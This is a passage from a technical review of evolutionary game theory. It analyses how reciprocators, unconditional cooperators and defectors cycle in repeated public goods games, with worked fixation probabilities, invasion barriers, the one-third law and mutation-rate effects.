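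In pairs, with behaviour close to that in the experiment, the population could settle at 11 per cent cooperators, 39 per cent defectors and 50 per cent moody conditional cooperators. Full defection was the other stable outcome. Grujić and colleagues found similar mixtures in groups of three and four, but fewer starting points led to them as groups grew. They found no such mixture in groups of five, though they did not prove that none exists at that size. They did prove that none can exist as group size goes to infinity. Replacing the moody players with ordinary conditional cooperators changed the numbers but not the pattern. The payoffs differ from those of the linear public goods game, because what a player gains by defecting depends on how many others cooperate.

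These equations describe populations in which all three strategies are always present, but a finite population with rare mutation loses strategies. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues review the generic version of the cycle, rock-paper-scissors, in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014). In that game, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other. Without mutation, two of the three strategies die out after a time roughly proportional to population size. With rare mutation, the cycle becomes a series of complete takeovers, separated by long waits for the right mutation. The cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC differs from rock-paper-scissors if reciprocity does not lower a player's payoff, because ALLC then does not beat TFT and can replace it only by neutral drift.

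### The cycle in groups of five

The same chain of takeovers can be calculated for a public goods game. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result, and uses the example from the earlier sections, with Z = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and β = 1. The strategies are ALLD, ALLC and proportional tit-for-tat (pTFT). The game has infinitely many rounds, pTFT players contribute in the first round, and nobody makes mistakes. Mutation is equally likely between any two strategies and is rare, so at most two strategies compete at once.

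In a group of four pTFT players and one defector, all four pTFT players contribute in round 1. Each then sees three contributors among its four co-players, so it contributes again with probability 0.75. The expected number of contributions falls by a quarter each round, from 4 to 3 to 2.25 and so on. Eventually there is a round in which nobody contributes, and nobody contributes after that. The group makes 16 contributions on average before this happens, from which the defector earns a total of 9.6 and each pTFT player 5.6. Averaged over infinitely many rounds, everyone's payoff is 0 per round. With more defectors, contributions collapse faster.

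A group of five pTFT players, by contrast, contributes forever and earns 2 per player per round. When m players in the population use pTFT and the rest use ALLD, the average payoffs are therefore:

- pTFT: (r − 1)c × C(m − 1, n − 1)/C(Z − 1, n − 1)
- ALLD: 0

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b players from a, and the fraction is the probability that all four co-players of a pTFT player also use pTFT. With ten pTFT players in the population, that probability is about 1 in 30,000, and they earn practically no more than defectors. With 50, the probability is 5.6 per cent, and they earn 0.11 more than defectors.

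Putting these payoffs into the fixation formula gives the probability that a single pTFT player takes over a population of defectors:

φ = 1/(1 + Σ exp(−β(r − 1)c C(m, n)/C(Z − 1, n − 1))), with m running from 1 to Z − 1.

The sum is about 44.5, so the probability is 1/45.5, or 0.022. That is only about twice the neutral value of 0.01, because pTFT has to spread through much of the population by chance before its advantage is large enough to matter.

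A lone defector has practically no chance of taking over a population of 99 pTFT players. Cooperation collapses in every group it joins, so it averages 0, while the others average 1.92. Among 99 ALLC players, a lone defector has a 35 per cent chance of taking over, as calculated earlier.

Finally, when only pTFT and ALLC are present, everyone contributes in every round and earns 2. Neither strategy has an advantage, and a single player of either type takes over with probability 1/Z. The six possible takeovers have these probabilities:

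| Everyone plays | One mutant plays | Probability that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | pTFT | 0.022 |
| ALLD | ALLC | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| pTFT | ALLC | 0.01 |
| pTFT | ALLD | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0.346 |
| ALLC | pTFT | 0.01 |

If we ignore the two tiny values, the population moves from ALLD only to pTFT, and from pTFT only to ALLC. From ALLC, it moves to ALLD 97 per cent of the time and back to pTFT the rest of the time. Imhof and colleagues found a cycle in the same direction in games played in pairs.

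In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For ALLD, this means

0.022 × (share of time at ALLD) = 0.346 × (share of time at ALLC),

so the population spends 15.7 times as long at ALLD as at ALLC. For pTFT it means

0.01 × (share at pTFT) = 0.022 × (share at ALLD) + 0.01 × (share at ALLC),

and inserting the first result makes the share at pTFT 35.6 times the share at ALLC. The three shares have to add up to 1, which leaves about 68 per cent for pTFT, 30 per cent for ALLD and 2 per cent for ALLC. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give a general formula for chains of three strategies, and it produces the same figures.

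On average, about 91 mutants appear in a population of defectors before one takes over. A pTFT population lasts for 200 mutants and an ALLC population for fewer than six, so a full cycle takes about 300 mutants.

Everyone contributes about 70 per cent of the time in this population, and the average payoff over the cycle is 1.4 per round out of a possible 2.

### How much depends on the assumptions

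The 70 per cent is only slightly above the level of contribution without selection. If β = 0, payoffs have no influence, so players copy each other at random and the population spends a third of its time at each strategy. Two of the three strategies contribute, so everyone contributes 67 per cent of the time. García and Traulsen (2025) make this objection to the three-strategy model of Imhof and colleagues in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. They consider the model a nice illustration of cycles but a problematic explanation of cooperation.

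Recalculating the public goods chain for other values of β shows what selection actually changes. The figures are percentages of time, rounded to whole numbers:

| Selection strength β | ALLD | pTFT | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 37 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 56 | 11 |
| 1 | 30 | 68 | 2 |
| 10 | 23 | 77 | 1 |

Up to β = 1, stronger selection hardly reduces the time the population spends in defection and mostly replaces one kind of contributor with another. The chain is therefore better evidence that reciprocators will be the main contributors than that contribution will be common.

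A fairer test includes every strategy of the same complexity. For pairs, García and Traulsen compared a model with only the three strategies to one with all eight that choose a first move and then respond to the partner's last move. Some of the extra strategies look pointless, such as cooperating once and then always defecting. Cooperation still evolved through reciprocity, but somewhat less than the three-strategy model had predicted. The figures for groups of five are not based on a comparably complete set, and the number of possible strategies is much larger for groups of that size.

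The 68 per cent of time spent at pTFT also depends on which mutations occur. In an earlier study of the same eight strategies, García and Traulsen let a mutation change only one instruction at a time. A player could not go directly from ALLD to tit-for-tat, because the two differ in both the first move and the response to cooperation. ALLD overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength than when all mutations were equally likely. Similarly, in the public goods chain, if defectors try pTFT a tenth as often as players make any other switch, the time at pTFT drops from 68 to 18 per cent and the time at ALLD rises to 81 per cent.

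A complexity cost is similarly harmful to reciprocity. Suppose pTFT players pay 0.01 per round, 1 per cent of the cost of contributing, to keep track of the others. This gives ALLC a slight advantage over pTFT and raises its probability of taking over from 0.01 to 0.016, while pTFT's probability of replacing defectors falls from 0.022 to 0.017. The population then spends 51 per cent of its time at pTFT and 46 per cent at ALLD. At a cost of 0.1 per round, it spends 99 per cent of its time at ALLD. Costly reciprocity therefore succeeds only if the cost is very small compared with what is at stake in each round. A cost that players pay only once per game meets this condition if the game is long enough.

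Larger populations favour pTFT as long as the game never ends. Its share rises to 78 per cent when the population grows from 100 to 1,000 players, and to 85 per cent with 10,000. ALLC's chance of replacing pTFT and pTFT's chance of replacing ALLD both shrink as the population grows, but the first shrinks faster. In a game that ends, the trend must eventually reverse, for the reason Fudenberg and Imhof give for pairs. A lone pTFT player among four defectors makes one contribution that they do not, and that loss no longer averages out to zero.

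Mistakes would also change the result. A single accidental defection in a group of pTFT players makes further defections likely, and unless someone later contributes by mistake, the group can end up defecting permanently. Imhof and colleagues found in 2007 that when pairs play an endless game, even very rare errors cause ALLD to take over large populations of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players.

### A different cycle: leaving the game

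Public goods games can also cycle without any reciprocity if players are free to stay out. Those who do, called loners, receive a fixed payoff that is higher than what a group of defectors earns but lower than what a group of contributors earns. Defectors spread when contributors are common, and they make the game so unrewarding that players leave it. Once most players have left, the rest play in small groups, where contributing can benefit the contributor. With r = 3 and only two participants, each unit contributed returns 1.5 units to the player who contributed it. Szolnoki and colleagues list such voluntary games among those in which cyclic dominance arises by itself. Contribution recovers because groups shrink, so the cycle works even if players meet only once and know nothing about each other's past. In the reciprocal cycle, everyone has to play, group size never changes, and defectors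 decline only because some players stop contributing to groups that contain them.

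## How reciprocators gain a foothold among defectors

Only reciprocators can displace a population of defectors, but the first one has nobody to reciprocate with. Suppose the worked example (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1) lasts 25 rounds on average (w = 0.96), and one threshold reciprocator with M of at least 2 appears among 99 defectors. It contributes 1 in the first round and gets back 0.6. It defects in every later round because nobody else contributed, so it ends the game with −0.4. Its four co-players get 0.6 each, an average of 0.024 across all 99 defectors. The reciprocator ends up 0.424 behind the average defector over the whole game, or 0.017 per round.

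Averaged over more rounds, this loss shrinks, reaching zero in an endless game, but it never becomes a gain. The reciprocator can earn more than the defectors only if its group includes other reciprocators.

### How common reciprocators have to be

In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1988) argued that this requirement becomes extremely restrictive as groups grow. The argument is simplest for the strictest reciprocators, who keep contributing only if all n members contributed (M = n). Compared with defecting, such a player gives up c(1 − r/n) in the first round. If all its co-players are reciprocators, it then gains (r − 1)c in each later round, of which there are w/(1 − w) on average. If even one co-player defects, it gains nothing in the later rounds.

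In a very large population with a share x of reciprocators, all n − 1 co-players are reciprocators with probability xⁿ⁻¹. Reciprocators and defectors earn the same when

xⁿ⁻¹ × (r − 1)c × w/(1 − w) = c(1 − r/n).

The solution, x*, is the invasion barrier, the share of the population that reciprocators must exceed to spread rather than decline. With 25 rounds and r = 3, the barrier is 30 per cent in groups of five, 63 per cent in groups of ten, 81 per cent in groups of 20 and 92 per cent in groups of 50. The exponent causes most of the increase. When half the population reciprocates, the chance that all of a reciprocator's co-players also reciprocate is one in 16 in a group of five, but about one in half a million in a group of 20.

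Reciprocators could get around the barrier if they met each other more often than chance would allow, for example because relatives live together. In pairs, a slight tendency to do so can be enough. Boyd and Richerson found that it helps much less in larger groups, but their result depends on how the groups form. Suppose that, on average, 10 per cent of a rare reciprocator's co-players in a group of five are also reciprocators. If each co-player's strategy is independent of the others', all four are reciprocators only once in 10,000 games, and the expected gain from the later rounds is 0.005, far less than the 0.4 lost in the first round. If reciprocators instead come as whole families, so that all four co-players are reciprocators in a tenth of games and none are in the rest, the expected gain is 4.8, although average relatedness is the same. Boyd and Richerson's calculation is close to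 the first case, so it can overstate the difficulty for populations in which relatives cluster.

### The one-third law for pairs

The barrier to rare reciprocators is absolute only in an infinite population. In a finite population of size Z, a few reciprocators can become many by luck, so we can compare a single reciprocator's fixation probability with that of a neutral mutant, 1/Z. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) made this comparison for tit-for-tat in two-player games, using the Moran process, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. They found that selection can favour a single tit-for-tat player replacing a population of defectors, even without family ties or clustering.

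Their condition for large populations and weak selection is known as the one-third law. If two strategies each do best against themselves, one is more likely than a neutral mutant to replace the other if its invasion barrier is below one third. In the ten-round game from the previous section, the barrier for TFT is about 6 per cent, well below that threshold. With these payoffs, the barrier is below one third only when the game lasts more than three rounds. In large populations, TFT can resist a rare defector when there are more than two rounds, so in a game averaging two and a half rounds, TFT could persist once established, but selection would not favour its replacing defectors.

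The formula for fixation probability shows where the one third comes from. Under weak selection, each ratio γᵢ is approximately 1 minus β times the payoff gap between reciprocators and defectors when there are i reciprocators. That gap enters every product γ₁γ₂⋯γₖ with k from i to Z − 1, so it counts Z − i times. In a population of 100, the gap at one reciprocator counts 99 times and the gap at 99 reciprocators counts once. A single reciprocator has a better than neutral chance if

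Σ (Z − i) × (payoff gap at i) > 0, with i running from 1 to Z − 1.

Reciprocators' early losses weigh more than their late gains because every successful lineage has to pass through low numbers, while most lineages never reach high ones. In two-player games, the payoff difference between reciprocators and defectors rises linearly with the reciprocators' share of the population, from a loss to a gain. With this weighting, the losses and gains cancel if the two strategies earn equal payoffs when reciprocators make up one third of the population.

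Very small populations are an exception, because helping a co-player there helps a sizeable part of the competition. Nowak and colleagues calculate that selection favours TFT only if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, or more than 6.75 in a population of four. Very large populations are also unfavourable unless selection is correspondingly weak, so TFT's chance of success relative to a neutral mutant is highest at an intermediate size.

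### The law for larger groups

Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, extended the analysis to groups and showed that selection can favour a single reciprocator there as well. For groups of n, the one third becomes

x* < [2/(n(n + 1))]^(1/(n − 1)).

With n = 2 this is 1/3 again. A more general condition makes the formula easier to understand. Let k be the number of reciprocators among a player's n − 1 co-players, and let dₖ be what the player gains over the whole game by being a reciprocator instead of a defector. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, give the condition for a better than neutral chance in a large population under weak selection as

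n d₀ + (n − 1)d₁ + … + 1 × dₙ₋₁ > 0.

The rule holds for a wide range of copying processes. In a group of five, the weights fall from 5 when no co-players reciprocate to 1 when all four do, and they add up to 15. A strict reciprocator loses 0.4 in the first round whatever the group's makeup, so its weighted loss is 15 × 0.4 = 6. It gains 2 in each later round only when all four co-players reciprocate, so that gain has a weight of 1. Three later rounds therefore offset the loss, and reciprocators are favoured in any game that lasts more than four rounds on average.

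The maximum barrier allowed under the law and the actual barrier both rise with group size. The table compares them for strict reciprocators with r = 3.

| Group size n | Barrier with 25 rounds | Highest barrier the law tolerates | Average rounds needed to meet the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 51% | 4 |
| 10 | 63% | 64% | 20 |
| 20 | 81% | 75% | 90 |
| 50 | 92% | 86% | 600 |

The conclusions of Boyd and Richerson and of Kurokawa and Ihara are therefore compatible. In a very large population that interacts in groups of ten, reciprocators must make up 63 per cent of the population before they spread by selection alone. In a finite population, a single reciprocator nevertheless has slightly better odds of taking over than a neutral mutant, because the few lineages that become common enough to spread by selection gain so much afterwards. Even so, in a population of 1,000, a mutant that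 selection favours may fail to take over 998 times out of 1,000.

Kurokawa and Ihara also found that larger groups can help cooperation emerge under certain conditions. The table shows the opposite with r fixed at 3, but r may itself depend on group size. Suppose that contributors always get back 60 per cent of their own contribution, so that r = 0.6n. The first-round loss then stays at 0.4, while each additional member makes full cooperation more valuable. Pairs need more than seven rounds on average to meet the law, and groups of four or five need about four. Groups of ten need 5.4 rounds, still fewer than pairs, but groups of 20 need 8.6.

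Real benefits probably do not grow in this way. Powers and Lehmann (2016) argue in *When is bigger better?* that theories of cooperation often make assumptions about group size that conflict with the evidence. For many collective tasks, they expect additional help to bring the most benefit in groups of intermediate size and very little in large groups.

The law also depends on weak selection. With 100 players, 25 rounds and payoffs measured per round, the exact formula gives a strict reciprocator in groups of five a fixation probability of 0.014 at β = 1, above the neutral 0.01, but only 0.0007 at β = 10. Each comparison is still only slightly biased against a rare reciprocator at β = 10, but the bias adds up over the roughly 30 steps to the barrier. In groups of ten, the probability is barely above 0.01 at β = 0.01 and falls to 0.004 at β = 1. Unless payoffs have very little influence on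 copying, the law overstates the prospects of reciprocity in groups that only just satisfy it.

Selection can also favour reciprocity overall even when reciprocators are unlikely to take over. Gokhale and Traulsen give a separate condition, with equal weight on all the dₖ, for one strategy to replace the other more easily than the reverse. Strict reciprocators in groups of 20 with r = 3 need an average of only 9.5 rounds to meet it, instead of 90. With 25 rounds, selection hinders takeovers by either strategy but hinders defectors more. If these are the only two strategies, the population spends most of its time at reciprocity but can take a very long time to get there.

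### When one contribution decides the outcome

Strict reciprocators miss the chance to cooperate whenever a group is just one cooperator short of full participation. More tolerant ones can cooperate without full participation, which makes cooperation easier to establish but allows free riding. Van Segbroeck and colleagues studied this trade-off by letting threshold reciprocators compete with unconditional defectors.

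Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, reduce the model to the list of gains d₀ to dₙ₋₁. There are three cases:

- With fewer than M − 1 reciprocators among the co-players, the group misses the threshold either way. The player loses c(1 − r/n) by reciprocating, once.
- With exactly M − 1, the player is pivotal. If it contributes in the first round, M members have done so and all of them continue. If it defects, the others stop. Reciprocating yields Mrc/n − c in every later round, minus the first-round loss.
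- With M or more, the others continue regardless. The player loses c(1 − r/n) by reciprocating, in every round.

For the worked example with 25 rounds, the gains over the whole game are:

| Reciprocators among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2 | −0.4 | 4.4 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| M = 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 18.8 | −10 | −10 |
| M = 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 33.2 | −10 |
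| M = 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 47.6 |

Each row contains only one positive number, so reciprocity is advantageous only because players are sometimes pivotal. A pivotal player has a selfish reason to contribute, because its decision determines whether it receives a share of M contributions in later rounds or nothing. When M = 1, this incentive disappears because reciprocators never stop contributing.

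The average gain in a large population is a weighted average of the numbers in a row, with weights that depend on the share of reciprocators. Peña and colleagues use the fact that, as this share rises from 0 to 1, the average gain cannot change sign more often than the numbers in the row do. For M = 2, 3 and 4, the numbers go from negative to positive to negative, so the average gain crosses zero at most twice. When reciprocators are rare, they seldom reach the threshold, and they decline. At intermediate shares, they are often pivotal, and they spread. When they are common, most groups would reach the threshold with one fewer, and defectors increase.

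The lower crossing is a coordination point, because a population just below it moves towards defection and one just above it moves towards reciprocity. The upper crossing is a coexistence point, because the population returns to it from either side. For M = 5, any defector ends contribution in its group, so the row changes sign only once and there is a coordination point but no coexistence point.

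Neither crossing exists for M below n if the game is too short. Peña and colleagues prove that both appear together once the average number of rounds passes a critical value, as Van Segbroeck and colleagues had also found. Solving for the worked example gives these values, with the percentages again for 25 rounds:

| Threshold M | Average rounds required | Coordination point | Coexistence point | Players contributing in later rounds |
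|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7 | 2% reciprocators | 19% reciprocators | 10% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6% | 65% | 57% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 15% | 93% | 90% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 30% | none | 100% |

The last column assumes that the population has settled at the coexistence point, or at full reciprocity for M = 5. Reciprocators with M = 2 can spread once they make up only 2 per cent of the population, but they tolerate so much free riding that few players contribute. Those with M = 5 bring about full contribution, but selection favours them only once they make up 30 per cent of the population.

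### Which threshold does best

A more tolerant threshold (a lower M) makes it easier for reciprocators to start spreading but harder for them to take over completely. For 100 players and β = 1, with payoffs per round, the fixation probability of a single reciprocator among defectors is 0.014 with M = 5, 0.025 with M = 4, 0.007 with M = 3 and practically zero with M = 2. Reciprocators with M = 3 pass their coordination point more easily than stricter ones, but then settle at about two thirds of the population. To take over completely, they have to get past this coexistence point by chance while the remaining defectors earn more than they do.

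Once the defectors have gone, all reciprocators contribute in every round and earn the same, whatever their thresholds, so thresholds can change by neutral drift. Defectors have almost no chance of taking over a population with M = 4 or 5, but a single defector takes over with a probability of about 0.27 when M = 3 and about 0.35 when M = 1 or 2. Drift towards lower thresholds therefore ends in defection, and the process starts again. Van Segbroeck and colleagues report such cycles of cooperation and defection, involving both coordination and coexistence.

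They also found that the level of fairness that emerges, measured by M, depends on the dilemma. In the worked example, where ALLD and the five thresholds compete under rare mutation and every switch is equally likely, the population spends 32 per cent of its time at M = 4, 23 per cent at M = 5, only 3 per cent at M = 3 and 39 per cent at ALLD. Raising r from 3 to 4 makes M = 3 the most common threshold, also with 32 per cent, and reduces ALLD's share to 13 per cent. The net loss from contributing is then smaller, so three contributors are enough to make a pivotal contribution worthwhile, and free riders have less of an advantage. These figures assume that nobody makes mistakes, which favours the strictest threshold, because a single accidental defection would end contribution in any group with M = 5.

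### Extortioners as a first step

All the threshold players above contribute again only if enough others did so in the previous round. More forgiving players could restart a group after a defection, but they have a harder time among defectors. Hilbe and colleagues studied this problem with zero-determinant strategies. In an endless game, a player with such a strategy can force a fixed relationship between its own average payoff and that of its co-players:

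average payoff of the others = s × own payoff + (1 − s)l.

The slope s determines how closely a player's payoff and the co-players' average move together, and the baseline l is what each member earns if everyone uses the strategy. For pTFT, s = 1 and the two payoffs are equal. Extortionate strategies have l = 0 and a slope between 0 and 1, so the co-players' average is a fraction of what the extortioner earns. Generous strategies have the highest possible baseline, l = (r − 1)c, and earn less than the co-players' average whenever the group does not fully cooperate.

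Suppose that s = 0.8 in the group of five, and that players respond only to the others' last moves. An extortioner is then 57 per cent as likely to contribute as a pTFT player would be, so its probability of contributing rises from 0 when none of the other four contributed to 0.57 when all of them did. A generous player's probability rises from 0.43 to 1 over the same range.

Hilbe and colleagues derive what a single player with any of these strategies earns per round in a group of defectors:

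payoff = (1 − n/(r + (n − r)s)) × l.

The expression in brackets is negative if s is below 1 and zero if s = 1, so no newcomer can earn more than the 0 that defectors earn among themselves. The generous player gets −0.17 per round because it keeps contributing when nobody reciprocates. A pTFT player gets 0 because its slope is 1, and an extortioner gets 0 because its baseline is zero. These two strategies soon stop contributing when nobody reciprocates, so they can spread among defectors by neutral drift, whatever the group size, provided the game never ends.

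A population of extortioners is no better off than one of defectors, since neither contributes in the long run, but extortioners respond when someone else contributes. In a group of one generous player and four extortioners, the generous player contributes in about half of all rounds and each extortioner in about an eighth. The generous player earns 0.10 per round and the extortioners 0.48 each. It still earns more than most extortioners in the population, who are in groups without a generous player and earn nothing. In a large population that still contains defectors, extortioners have to make up roughly 77 per cent of the population before a rare generous player earns more than zero.

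Fewer pTFT players are needed because they return more of what they receive. A generous player breaks even in a group with two pTFT players and two defectors, and earns 0.28 per round with three pTFT players and one defector. The defectors in these groups still earn more than the generous player, so generosity again spreads only if groups with generous players do well enough.

In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of small groups, generous players could not spread from small numbers when defectors were the only other type. Adding extortioners made this possible. Extortioners spread among the defectors by drift, and once they were common enough, generous players replaced them. Adding pTFT had a similar effect. In groups of eight, the population ended up with defectors or extortioners instead, because generous players could no longer compete.

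## Why reciprocators make up most of those who contribute

In the worked chain, with 100 players in groups of five, the whole population contributes about 70 per cent of the time, and during 97 per cent of that time the contributors are pTFT players. The first figure depends largely on how easily reciprocators replace defectors, while the second depends on how quickly reciprocity turns into ALLC and how long ALLC then lasts. Reciprocators can therefore make up nearly all contributors even in a population where hardly anyone contributes.

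### Slow drift in, fast selection out

The population reaches ALLC only from pTFT, and when it leaves pTFT it always moves to ALLC. The two strategies therefore have equally many periods, so the one whose periods last longer takes up more of the total time.

The long-run balance of flows gives the exact ratio. The population must enter ALLC as often as it leaves, which means

(time at pTFT) × (chance ALLC replaces pTFT) = (time at ALLC) × (chance ALLD replaces ALLC + chance pTFT replaces ALLC).

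Each chance here is the fixation probability of a single mutant. The mutation rates are equal, so they cancel. Rearranging gives

(time at pTFT)/(time at ALLC) = (0.346 + 0.01)/0.01 ≈ 36.

Without defectors, pTFT and ALLC players earn the same, so a single player of either type takes over a population of the other with probability 1/Z. The ratio is therefore 1 + Zφ, where φ is the probability that one defector takes over a population of ALLC players. Because φ is at most 1, the ratio cannot exceed Z + 1, or 101 in this example.

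The ratio does not depend on the chance that pTFT replaces ALLD. Making that replacement less likely reduces the time at pTFT and ALLC by the same proportion, so contribution becomes rarer but the mix of contributors stays the same.

### What changes the ratio

The table varies one assumption of the worked chain at a time. The first row has β = 1, Z = 100 and r = 3.

| Change | Time everyone contributes | Part of that time at pTFT | Ratio of pTFT to ALLC |
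|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 97% | 36 |
| β = 0 | 67% | 50% | 1 |
| β = 0.01 | 66% | 56% | 1.3 |
| β = 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 5 |
| β = 10 | 77% | 99% | 100 |
| Z = 1,000 | 78% | 99.7% | 332 |
| r = 4 | 72% | 96% | 22 |
| Defectors try pTFT a tenth as often | 19% | 97% | 36 |
| pTFT costs 0.01 per round | 54% | 96% | 22 |
| pTFT costs 0.1 per round | 1% | 78% | 3.6 |

Without selection (β = 0), reciprocators have no advantage over ALLC. The short formula 1 + Zφ does not apply in this case because ALLC can displace ALLD by chance.

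In a population of 1,000, a defector still takes over ALLC with a probability of about 0.33, but ALLC's chance of replacing pTFT by drift falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This drop accounts for almost all of the increase in the ratio from 36 to 332. The chance that pTFT replaces ALLD falls less, from 0.022 to 0.0036. The population spends 22 per cent of its time at ALLD and only 0.2 per cent at ALLC.

Raising r to 4 makes contribution slightly more common but reciprocators slightly less dominant. Free riding then gives less of an advantage, so defectors eliminate ALLC more slowly.

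A cost of reciprocity reduces both total contributions and the share of them that comes from reciprocators. Execution errors can have a similar effect because they too can give ALLC an advantage over pTFT.

### When nearly everyone defects

In the three-strategy model of Tkadlec and colleagues, where pairs of players use ALLD, ALLC or generous tit-for-tat, one of the two results holds while the other almost completely fails. With 100 players, a cost of 0.7, β = 10 and rare mutation, nearly everyone defects.

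By the fixation formula, generous tit-for-tat has only about a 1 in 225,000 chance of replacing ALLD in this model, and the population defects 99.95 per cent of the time. But a single defector takes over a population of ALLC players with a probability of 0.999, while ALLC and generous tit-for-tat replace each other only by drift. In the remaining time, when players cooperate, generous tit-for-tat is therefore about 101 times as common as ALLC.

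Tkadlec and colleagues also prove that when mutations are rare, sufficiently large populations in this three-strategy model consist of defectors almost all the time. In the worked chain, larger populations instead favour pTFT. The results differ because generous tit-for-tat cooperates with defectors in a tenth of all rounds, so it faces an invasion barrier even in an endless game, whereas pTFT does not.

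This exemption is fragile. If pTFT reduced its players' payoffs by just 0.01 per round, a population of 10,000 would consist of ALLD players practically all the time, although pTFT would still be about 33 times as common as ALLC.

Tkadlec and colleagues tested the role of drift by replacing ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, so that the population could not drift from reciprocators to unconditional contributors. As mutation became rarer, cooperation then approached 100 per cent instead of zero. With ALLC present, rare defectors had been able to take over only after it displaced generous tit-for-tat.

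### More than three strategies

Adding strategies changes the ratio even if none of them changes the payoffs of the others. If ten strategies, instead of one, always contribute and are equally easy to exploit, reciprocators have ten times as many ways to drift into an exploitable state, and the ratio of pTFT to all ten combined falls from 36 to 3.6. With ten versions of pTFT and one ALLC, the ratio rises from 36 to only about 45, because defectors remain the main threat to ALLC.

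A larger set of strategies usually contains many such neutral mutants. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that some of them allow other mutants to spread, which can be more or less cooperative than the original strategy. They therefore expect cycles to be common in repeated games between pairs. A population of reciprocators can be lost without ever passing through pure ALLC, and a population of defectors can drift to a strategy that reciprocators can displace.

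The outcome also depends on which strategies arise from which. The ratio includes how often reciprocators try ALLC, multiplied by the chance that ALLC replaces them, so if they tried it ten times as often, the ratio would also drop to 3.6. García and Traulsen found a more extreme case among the eight strategies that respond to a partner's last move. When they changed which strategies could mutate into which, a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates became the most common under strong selection. It had an advantage over every strategy it could mutate into. They call the arrangement arbitrary, but it shows that payoffs alone do not guarantee that reciprocators will be the main contributors.

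The threshold strategies of the previous section offer a limited check for groups of five. When ALLD competed with reciprocators of every threshold from 1 to 5, those with M = 4 or 5 accounted for about 90 per cent of the time that everyone contributed. But this competition included only six strategies, far fewer than the full set of 128.

### How frequent mutation stops the drift in pairs

The ratio of 36 describes a sequence of uniform populations. If mutation is frequent, populations contain several strategies at once, and defectors can arrive before drift between pTFT and ALLC has finished. In a large population without defectors, a newcomer playing ALLD does better than everyone else once ALLC makes up more than about 59 per cent of the contributors. Pure ALLC populations then become rare, but ALLC players can still be a large minority or a small majority of those who contribute. If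 the two strategies earned equal payoffs, regular mutation in both directions would push them towards equal numbers.

In pairs, the defectors that mutation introduces do give generous tit-for-tat and ALLC different payoffs. A generous tit-for-tat player loses 0.07 per round to a defector in the three-strategy model, and an ALLC player loses 0.7. If one of the 100 players always defects and nobody copies that player, ALLC's chance of replacing generous tit-for-tat drops from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. In a real run, the number of defectors would change, and it would rise as ALLC spread, so this calculation covers only the start of the drift.

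Mutation also makes it harder for defection to persist. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) found a related effect in equations for games between pairs. In one example, the population could settle near ALLD only when the mutation rate was below about 0.005.

Tkadlec and colleagues then let players choose any pair of probabilities of cooperating (p, q), instead of just three strategies. Here p applies after the partner cooperated and q after the partner defected. ALLD is (0, 0), ALLC is (1, 1), and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and a lower q. With 100 players, β = 10 and a cost half as large as the benefit, the population concentrated in two regions: defectors with q = 0 and p up to 0.5, and generous tit-for-tat players with p = 1 and q up to 0.5.

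Defectors were more common at a mutation rate of 0.0001, and generous tit-for-tat was more common at 0.01. Players in neither region cooperated regardless of what their partner did. This is stronger evidence than the three-strategy model provides that most cooperators reciprocate, because players here could settle on any degree of generosity, up to always cooperating (ALLC).

With 100 players, cooperation was highest at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03 for these strategies, and between 0.03 and 0.05 when players also considered their own last move. As the rate rose further towards 1, where everyone picked a strategy at random, cooperation first collapsed and then approached 50 per cent.

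These results also limit what the rare-mutation shortcut can predict. It would give the wrong answer in the three-strategy model of Tkadlec and colleagues, where the most common strategy changes from ALLD to generous tit-for-tat as mutation becomes more frequent. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020), however, argues that the shortcut can predict how often each strategy is the most common one even at high mutation rates, when populations are mixed.

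Some of the benefit comes from players behaving differently, even if others don't copy them. Tkadlec and colleagues let players occasionally follow a random strategy without passing it on to their imitators. In the three-strategy model with rare mutation, this produced high cooperation at a cost of 0.6. At a cost of 0.7, it never raised cooperation above 50 per cent, whereas ordinary mutation at a suitable rate had raised it to about 90 per cent.

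### Why population size matters

Nowak simulated games between pairs in populations of up to 100,000. The most detailed runs use a cost of 0.95 and a benefit of 1, so two cooperators gain only 0.05 each per round. A player's probability of cooperating depends on both players' last moves and always stays between 0.0001 and 0.9999. A cooperative period begins when the average payoff rises above 90 per cent of the maximum and ends when it falls below 70 per cent. A period of defection begins when the average payoff falls below 10 per cent and ends when it rises above 30 per cent.

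At β = 10 and very low mutation rates, periods of defection lasted about 270,000 generations in populations of 100 players and 80,000 generations in populations of 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations. More frequent mutation helped populations of every size escape defection, until it became frequent enough to disrupt selection.

Cooperative periods depended much more on population size:

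- With 100 players, they became steadily shorter as mutation increased.
- With 500 players, they first became shorter and then recovered to about 15,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.0005, slightly below their length under very rare mutation.
- With 1,000 players, they reached about 50,000 generations at a rate of 0.0003, roughly two and a half times their length under very rare mutation.

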